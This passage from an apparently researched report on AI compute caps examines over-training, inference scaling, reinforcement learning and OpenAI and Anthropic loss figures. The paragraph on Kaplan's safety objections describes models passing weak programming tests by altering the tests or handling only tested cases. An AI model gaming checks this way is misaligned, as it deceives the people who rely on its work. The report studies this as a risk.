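Rephrasing could therefore still work under a cap on teachers, while the gains that depend on a stronger model would probably come early and then stop growing. Suppose that old teachers double developers' effective compute in the first year after a falling cap takes effect, and add nothing more in the second. A regulator should correct the index by a factor of 2 in both years. If the regulator assumed that the first year's gain would repeat, it would correct by a factor of 4 in the second year and set the cap at half the right level.

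## Longer training of smaller models and inference compute

Besides distillation, developers can improve a small model by training it on far more text than a model of its size would normally get. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) calls this over-training. For a given amount of training compute, pretraining loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026). Alibaba trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026).

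Companies train smaller models for longer because a model a quarter of the size costs about a quarter as much to run. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size. A cheaper model can also reason for longer or make more attempts on the same running budget. Under a cap on training FLOP, developers can still change a model's size and how they run it, but a fixed-recipe index holds both at their base-year levels.

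### More tokens or more months

"Longer training" can also mean spending more months on fewer chips. This can get a developer around a limit on chips, but not a cap on FLOP, because the total is the same however slowly the chips work. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities could perform 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, a run that only the treaty's separate limit on FLOP rules out.

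Waiting has a cost of its own, because a developer usually has to choose the training method at the start. Suppose that efficiency triples every year, that the developer has a fixed set of chips, and that the model must be ready by a certain date. An earlier start gives more computation but older methods. If the run lasts d years, effective compute is proportional to

d × 3⁻ᵈ

Effective compute is highest when the length of the training run, d, is 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. A two-year run ending on the same date would deliver a third less. If efficiency grew by only 50% a year, perhaps because of a ban on research, the best length would be about two and a half years. Slower research would therefore make longer runs a more worthwhile way to get around a chip limit.

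### What a smaller model gives up

In the Chinchilla law, the reducible loss is the sum of a model-size term and a training-text term. Gadre and colleagues assume that both terms have the same exponent, which makes them equal at the compute-optimal size. A developer that cuts the model to a quarter of that size can train it on four times as much text with the same compute. If both exponents are 0.35, the size term grows by a factor of 4^0.35, or 1.62, and the text term shrinks to 0.62 of what it was. The average of the two factors is 1.12, so the reducible loss rises by 12%.

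Under the same assumptions, reducible loss is inversely proportional to the 0.175th power of training compute when model size and the amount of training text grow together. A compute-optimal model would match the quarter-size model's loss with 52% as much training compute. The table gives the results for runs at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extra reducible loss | Compute an optimal model needs for the same loss | Running cost per token |
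|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | none | 100% | 1 |
| 46 billion | 3.7 trillion | 80 | 3% | 85% | 1/2 |
| 23 billion | 7.3 trillion | 320 | 12% | 52% | 1/4 |
| 11 billion | 14.6 trillion | 1,280 | 28% | 25% | 1/8 |

The first halving carries a small penalty, and each further halving adds a larger one. Gadre and colleagues tested how well the law holds for over-trained models by training 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. From runs that used 300 times less compute, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. They also found that loss falls with compute at the same rate whatever the ratio of tokens to parameters, so the percentages in the table should be similar at a lower cap. Their highest ratio was 640 tokens per parameter, so the last row is an extrapolation.

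If a regulator based its index on the loss of developers' newest models, a move to quarter-size models would lower the index from 1 to 0.52, and the division rule would raise the cap to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet the smaller models might be more useful to their users. Suppose the compute-optimal model solves 20% of a set of equally hard programming problems in one attempt, and an automatic test shows which answers are right. The quarter-size model can make four attempts at each problem for the same running cost, so it would also solve 20% if each attempt had a 5.4% chance of success. With a 12% chance per attempt, it would solve 40%.

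Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 106 small models in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They compared models that had each used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute and gave them the same inference compute, so smaller models could make more attempts. On Lambada, which tests predicting a passage's last word, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters got 49.9% right with about 27 attempts per question. The best conventionally trained model, with 455 million parameters, got 27.3% right with about two attempts per question. Overtrained models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, although the scores on ARC-Easy were only 0.14% and 0.07%.

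The over-trained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, but it sometimes shrank. After one kind of fine-tuning, the over-trained model led 66.8% to 57.6% on a set of science questions. Roberts, Cho and colleagues cite earlier work showing that over-trained models are harder to fine-tune. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which in practice requires a perfect checker.

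### When a cap favours larger models

Before a cap, a company can over-train a smaller model without losing quality by using more training compute. In the formula, a quarter-size model needs 4.1 times as much training compute to match the loss of the optimal one. If the optimal model has 91 billion parameters, the smaller model's inference savings offset the extra training compute after about 23 trillion tokens of use, which a service producing a trillion tokens a day would reach in just over three weeks. A model smaller than 14% of the optimal size could never match the optimal model's loss, however much text it was trained on. Ruiloba Portilla cites another estimate that puts the practical minimum at around 30%, and work by Huang and colleagues in which models below a critical size couldn't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data.

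At the cap, a developer can't legally make up for a model's smaller size with extra training, so a smaller model has to be a worse one. A developer that cares more about capability than running costs might move back towards larger models. The roughly 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Llama 3 8B could instead have trained a 77-billion-parameter model at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. By the formula, the larger model's loss would have matched that of the 8-billion-parameter recipe scaled up to about five times the training compute, though each token would have taken nearly ten times as much compute to generate.

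If the base-year recipe resembled Llama 3 8B, this switch would cause substitution bias because developers already knew how to train the larger model but had preferred the cheaper one. The fivefold figure is uncertain because Llama 3's ratio is about three times the highest that Gadre and colleagues tested, and the best ratio varies with the training text. Still, the example shows that an index could miss gains from changing model size in either direction. A developer serving millions of people might choose a smaller model, and one trying to solve a few difficult problems might choose a larger one.

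### Repeating text

Over-training needs a lot of text. The strictest filter discussed earlier leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens of web text. The quarter-size model in the table would train on all of it about twice, and the 11-billion-parameter model almost four times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, and that further passes helped less and less. By that standard, text supply would hardly restrict either model.

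A developer could stretch the supply of training data further by loosening the filter or rephrasing documents, and would need fewer tokens under a lower cap. With a cap of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter-size model would need only 4.2 trillion tokens, little more than one pass through the data.

Some developers respond to a shortage of text by doing more computation on each training example. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* describes several such methods, which produce models that take about as much compute to run as ordinary ones. These methods would be less attractive under a cap, because they save text by using more training compute. Repeating text also uses training compute, since the FLOP count includes every token the model processes, whether or not the model has seen it before.

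### Ways to spend compute on an answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which lets it break a problem into steps and correct mistakes. Developers now train models to do this at length. A model can also answer the same question many times, and a program, another model or a majority vote then picks the answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls the first approach sequential and the second parallel. Search combines the two by extending the most promising lines of reasoning and dropping the rest. Teams of agents divide a job between several copies of a model, which may also check one another's work.

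Search is much older than language models. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, examined far fewer because one neural network suggested promising moves and another judged the resulting positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played much better with search than without it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that language models were slower to benefit from search because early models produced weak answers, checking an answer was often about as hard as writing one, and users expected replies almost at once.

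If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 40%, and a hundred raise it to 99%. Real tests contain problems of different difficulty. If the chance per attempt is 5% for half the problems and 0.01% for the other half, a hundred attempts solve only about half of them, and most of the rest would take thousands more. This is one reason scores usually rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, so each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last.

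### Exchange rates between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much inference could make up for less training. They repeated and extended Jones's 2021 experiments on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They varied both the training of AlphaZero-style programs and the number of positions searched before each move. For weaker players, a little over 40 times as much search made up for a tenfold cut in training. Near perfect play, 13 times as much search made up for a 40-fold cut, because larger networks alone couldn't reach that level, but the tradeoff disappeared at perfect play.

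For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson combined evidence on several techniques into rules of thumb, which are rougher than the Hex results. Roberts, Cho and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Snell and colleagues, in which smaller models with more inference compute could outperform larger ones.

Ruiloba Portilla used public test results for recent models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The study reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts imply about 14-fold. The table lists these estimates.

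| Setting | Cut in training compute | Increase in inference needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, weaker play | 10-fold | just over 40-fold | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Hex, near-perfect play | 40-fold | 13-fold | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Most language tasks | about 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Tasks that break into steps | about 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold | Villalobos and Atkinson |
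| Programming, few answers checked | 10-fold | 28-fold | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Programming and formal proofs, cheap checks | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| GPQA Diamond, score of 70% | about 10-fold | 14-fold (tokens) | Ruiloba Portilla |

The last row may overstate the increase in inference compute, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and does fewer operations per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, a tenfold cut in training compute reduces the compute per token by a factor of about 3.2. The 14-fold increase in tokens would then increase inference compute about 4.5-fold. However, the models also differed in age and recipe, and outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most commercial models.

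If the result on GPQA Diamond applied more widely, a lawful model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with ten times as much, provided someone paid for the extra tokens. An index that kept the base-year number of tokens per question would not capture this gain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to regulate inference, suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference compute. It offers no measurement of this, and by the rule of thumb for tasks that break into steps, a hundredfold cut in training would take 100 to 1,000 times as much inference.

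Combining techniques can raise the total saving. Villalobos and Atkinson found cases where the savings factors of two techniques multiplied in full, but they expected most pairs to overlap. They put the practical limit at a 100- to 1,000-fold saving. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise says that the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

### Where extra inference stops helping

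The usefulness of repeated sampling depends heavily on the checker. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't raise that percentage. Mathematicians can check a formal proof by computer, but nobody has a similar test for a business plan or a legal argument. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which using compute for inference beats using it for training only when the judge of the answers is good and the task is easy enough.

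Another limit is that a model that never learned an obscure fact usually can't recover it by thinking for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson left tasks that depend on specific knowledge out of their main rule of thumb. A model with a search engine could look the fact up, but it would still need to know what to search for.

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period studied, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any number of tokens. The effect of extra inference also varied between tests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, and released both on the same day. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from a given proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the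 smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on harder tests, where a cap's effect on dangerous abilities would matter most.

Such a plateau can also result from how people run a test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, while published tests typically allow about 64,000. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and when their working notes grew too long, software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on that exam, on hard mathematics and on tasks in a computer terminal. Larger budgets also helped substantially with hacking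 tasks, but gains were weaker on other tests.

McFadyen and colleagues ran five tests, each with and without telling the model whether its answers were correct. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on repairing software, where the model could use it to decide whether to keep looking. A user might have automatic tests for software but seldom has an answer key for expert questions, so scores with feedback may overstate what inference compute can achieve in ordinary use. Allowing several submissions improved results even without feedback. Splitting the budget between separate attempts worked best for questions the model could answer in text alone, and worst for long tasks where each attempt had to start from scratch.

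Inference also costs money each time a model is used. A model with 23 billion parameters uses about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so the 10²⁴ FLOP allowed for training it would generate about 22 trillion tokens. Making every answer 100 times longer would be expensive for a company serving the public. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) points out that if performance depends on inference, each copy of a model needs more compute, so a company can run fewer copies at once.

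Inference compute is a much weaker limit when a developer has only a small number of important problems to solve. A developer could spend a billion tokens on each of 1,000 problems for 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 5% of the compute used to train the model. MIRI's draft treaty wouldn't count any of this towards the cap. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that developers might keep versions of their models that use this much inference compute for their own research. A regulator that judged capability by the publicly sold version, which uses less, would then underestimate what the developer had.

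Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference can also raise a model's ability permanently if developers train on the best answers it produces. Ruiloba Portilla finds this possibility harder to dismiss than the direct use of inference, because falling prices make such training data cheaper, but found no direct evidence in public data that developers had used inference to improve models in this way.

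### How much recent progress rests on inference spending

Researchers disagree about how much of the recent improvement in AI comes from using more compute to write longer answers. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model trained to reason at length, with the earlier model it was probably built from. Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at the number of tokens the older model wrote. Ord attributes this gap to better training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

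| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad-style mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the competition problems, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to better training and half to longer answers, by comparing the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off. Ord points out that even then Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so their method counted some of the effect of length as better training. But Ord's figures come from one pair of models, and the two causes aren't really separate, because training taught the newer model to use long reasoning well. The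 older model might have gained little from writing more.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied many more models and used the price of running each one on a test as a measure of inference compute. Among the models with the best score for their price, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year. With price held constant, they rose by 0.68 a year, so about half the progress was associated with higher spending. Holding price constant made much less difference on olympiad-style mathematics, where the annual gain fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, where it fell from 1.1 to 0.89.

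The study found no such effect among the record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, whose progress was 1.00 units a year with or without an adjustment for price. There were only seven of these models, too few to reliably separate the effect of price from that of time, because prices rose over time. Price is also an imperfect measure of inference compute, since it depends on competition and the cost of chips.

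Both studies used tests with short questions, but agents also do longer jobs, which take more computation. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that people often confuse using more computation because the job is longer with using more on the same job. Suppose one model completes a one-hour task for $3 and its successor completes a ten-hour task for $30. The total cost is ten times higher, but the cost per hour of human work replaced is the same. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came from this kind of move to longer tasks, though it illustrated the argument with made-up data.

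A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, tests the idea with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. On tasks near the length at which each model succeeds half the time, successful runs typically cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share didn't rise from one model to the next. The length of task that models could complete doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether or not the analysis excluded expensive successes, even when it excluded all those above 1/32 of the human cost.

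Ord worried that agents' costs might be growing faster than the length of the tasks they could do. The LessWrong post argues that this worry came from dividing the largest budget a model needed on any task by the length of a typical task. For example, GPT-5 succeeded on one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. This criticism seems right about the level of costs. The evidence on their trend is weaker, because models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length, and METR ran different models with different supporting software.

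Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also argues, against Ord, that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so expensive results soon become cheap. Estimates of how quickly vary widely. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, while Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, on a different collection of tests, was 73-fold.

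This dispute is mostly about whether AI will remain cheaper than human labour, but a regulator setting a compute cap has to choose how large an inference budget to test models with. Even if agents always cost 3% of what people do, an agent would cost about 16 times as much on an eight-hour task as on a half-hour one. If the index kept the base-year token budget, the agent would run out of tokens before it finished, and the index would show little progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets, so this error would probably grow. But if the regulator let the budget rise each year, the index would count extra spending on inference as greater training efficiency, and the cap would fall even if training methods hadn't improved. To separate inference spending from training efficiency, the regulator would have to test each model at several inference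 budgets and combine training and inference compute in one measure.

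## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Models learn to use long reasoning well mainly through reinforcement learning. A compute cap can count the FLOP used in this training, but an index built on pretraining loss does not capture the resulting improvement, because developers usually measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how far loss and capability can diverge.

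### Training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs a pretrained model and a large collection of problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning. The program scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

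A common version of reinforcement learning compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of groups of 16 would contain a success. The method therefore works only if pretraining has already made the model good enough to succeed occasionally. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

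Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability, and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that word. The average over a long text is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 41%. Solving problems is a different skill, and a model can get much better at it without getting better at predicting what somebody else wrote. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that letting the model reason before it answers doesn't lower the loss either.

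All three legal texts compared earlier count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP sets aside a tenth of it for reinforcement learning on a model with 40 billion parameters. Each token in an attempt takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP in all. The compute set aside is enough for about 310 billion tokens, or 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of nearly 2 million problems. Pretraining then gets 10% less compute, which by the Chinchilla law raises the loss from 1.911 to 1.915.

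A regulator following the fixed recipe would leave the index at 1, however much reinforcement learning improved the model. A regulator that compared the loss of developers' newest models with their total training compute would do worse, because its index would fall. The base-year recipe could have reached a loss of 1.915 with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the index would drop to 0.9, and the division rule would raise the cap to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP while models were becoming more capable.

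### Similar losses, different abilities

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), OpenAI tested all the models on the same material from its own codebase and had kept that material out of training.

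GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 by this measure, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

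Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and compared it with a capability index, a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has an internal version. The table gives figures from Kaplan's article as reported by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page.

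| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | close to the other two Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | close to the other two Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | close to the other two Sonnets | 140 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points lower than o3. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could not have built GPT-4.5 but could still have built o3. Kaplan drew the same conclusion, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

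The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan also chose these models to illustrate a point, and Anthropic calculated the scores itself. A broader test on openly available models found a similar but less dramatic pattern.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly models improve when loss stays the same. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used a linear formula to predict each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model as it stood after pretraining). At a given loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (plausible range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress (plausible range 35% to 75%) would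 have happened without any fall in loss.

The 52% covers all improvements made after pretraining, including fine-tuning and longer answers as well as reinforcement learning. Some open models may also have learned from the outputs of stronger commercial ones. Ivanov doesn't know whether the figure applies to the leading companies, or whether it would hold if a limit on loss left post-training and inference as the only ways to improve. Developers might then put more effort into both, or they might run out of gains sooner without better base models.

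Suppose the same share applied under a compute cap, so that 48% of each efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, showed up in the loss. If efficiency tripled every year, an index based on loss would rise from 1 to 1.7 after a year instead of to 3, leaving the cap 1.8 times too high. After two years, the cap would be 3.1 times too high.

### How much reinforcement learning explains

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. But o3 also writes far more before it answers, so part of the gap comes from inference compute, as it does in Ord's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor.

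The timing of past progress is some further evidence. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Companies began to concentrate on reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the time of this speedup. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024.

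Looking at companies separately makes the link more convincing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still updated after 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration reflected progress at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning produced the same gain at both companies but reached Anthropic later, a simpler explanation than the common one that AI coding agents sped up Anthropic's research. Two accelerations of similar size fit this account well, but the data are sparse, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly when each scaled up reinforcement learning.

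OpenAI and Anthropic achieved all these gains without a cap on their training compute. Their results show that developers can raise capability substantially at the same pretraining loss, but not that a cap would lead them to do so. Neither company has published the FLOP it spent on reinforcement learning for the models in the table, so no one can calculate the capability gained per FLOP from these figures.

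Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these were the most capable models of their time. Kaplan still thinks computation may be the most important resource in AI research, 凤凰网科技 reports. Both can be true because a company can use many chips for experiments and for running its models while keeping each training run fairly small.

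The regulator's choice of base year determines whether the gain from reinforcement learning counts as substitution bias or quality bias. A 2023 recipe would omit large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, much as the CPI omitted the cellular phone, so most of the method's later effect would be quality bias. A 2026 recipe would already include it, so spending more on the same methods would cause substitution bias.

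### Why an index could push developers towards it

Kaplan warns that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit applied only to pretraining. A cap on total training compute creates less of this pressure because reinforcement learning uses the same FLOP allowance. A developer would move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning only as long as each FLOP was more useful there. Lowering the cap might reduce the compute used for both in proportion.

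An index based on loss would again push developers to favor reinforcement learning over pretraining, because the regulator would cancel gains from better pretraining by lowering the cap, while developers would keep any gains from better reinforcement learning. A single company might still prefer to work on pretraining, since it would benefit before the cap came down and the lower cap would also constrain its rivals.

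Much of the work in reinforcement learning also uses little computation. A company has to create environments, software in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and people can write the problems and checks. Anthropic has thousands of these environments. Instead of paying for a larger training run, a developer could spend the money on more and better environments, which would add almost nothing to its FLOP total.

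The shift may be smaller partly because reinforcement learning gets very little information from each attempt. A pass or fail conveys at most one bit, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and the average is about 0.3 bits if the model succeeds 5% of the time. A pretraining loss of 0.9 nats per token is about 1.3 bits per token, so pretraining on 10,000 tokens exposes a model to about 13,000 bits that it couldn't predict. Most of those bits don't help it solve problems, which is why a small amount of well-chosen feedback can make a large difference. But long attempts at hard problems use many FLOP for each bit of feedback, and a developer under a tight cap might not be able to run many of them.

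Reinforcement learning may also need better base models to keep improving. If reinforcement learning and base model quality are strong complements, the elasticity of substitution between them is low, and a cap on computation would hold back both. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this unsettled. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI better at AI research than any human. Such a system could probably build still more capable models without lowering the loss. This forecast goes beyond the evidence from o1 and o3, which shows that a base model with roughly GPT-4's loss had a lot of unused potential in 2024.

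Kaplan objects to encouraging reinforcement learning mainly on safety grounds, fearing that a greater emphasis on it would raise the risk of models acting against people's intentions. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes a check. If a programming task has weak tests, a model may pass by altering the tests or writing code that handles only the tested cases, and training then reinforces this behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技. If developers met a cap by relying more on such training, the resulting model could therefore be no more capable than the regulator intended but less predictable. Better checks would reduce the danger, but a company under pressure to produce many environments quickly might inspect each one less carefully.

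### The fall in loss since early 2026

At the start of 2025, pretraining seemed to be losing importance. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their rules on ever larger pretraining runs just as that approach might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures for 2026 show a rapid recovery. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a ratio between about 4 and 10, according to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

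The exact ratio depends on a few models. The earlier rate also averages two very different periods, a sharp drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then almost three years with little change. Still, the recent improvement is large. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than the company's best public model, 机器之心 reports. Pretraining and capability can evidently improve together, and an index that tracked loss would detect at least part of such an advance.

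OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem in a model released around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, and afterward use computing capacity that was already available for a larger run. gw considers this the default explanation. It fits the long flat period before the fall, and it implies that the rapid improvement might not last. Pachocki is more optimistic about the pace, and thinks a burst of discoveries in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing.

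Part of the change might also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Ord suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI had only a small amount of text for the test. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would give them an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov checked this by testing open models on code, web text and other material, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the main result.

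Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token contains more text on average and is harder to predict. The loss per token would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 even if the model predicted the whole text equally well. An uncorrected change could therefore have made progress between GPT-4 and 2026 look slower than it was. It would not explain the different scores of GPT-4o and o1 if both use the newer tokenizer.

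METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less marked than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to be entirely an error in OpenAI's test.

The published curves plot loss against time, so they don't measure efficiency. A model can reach a lower loss through better methods or more compute. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP. If gw is right about the unused computing capacity, some of the fall in loss came from larger runs that a cap would have forbidden. A regulator that attributed the whole fall to efficiency would lower the cap too far.

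Neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026, when loss began falling faster. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered in a note on 5 December. They suggest that a model's results depend both on how well its base model predicts text and on how effectively it uses additional output tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models got much better at using tokens while their loss barely changed. In 2026, more of the progress came from better prediction, so the combined rate of progress stayed about the same. Both indices would pick up either improvement because they let models use varying numbers of tokens. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports, and the researchers present the idea as a hypothesis.

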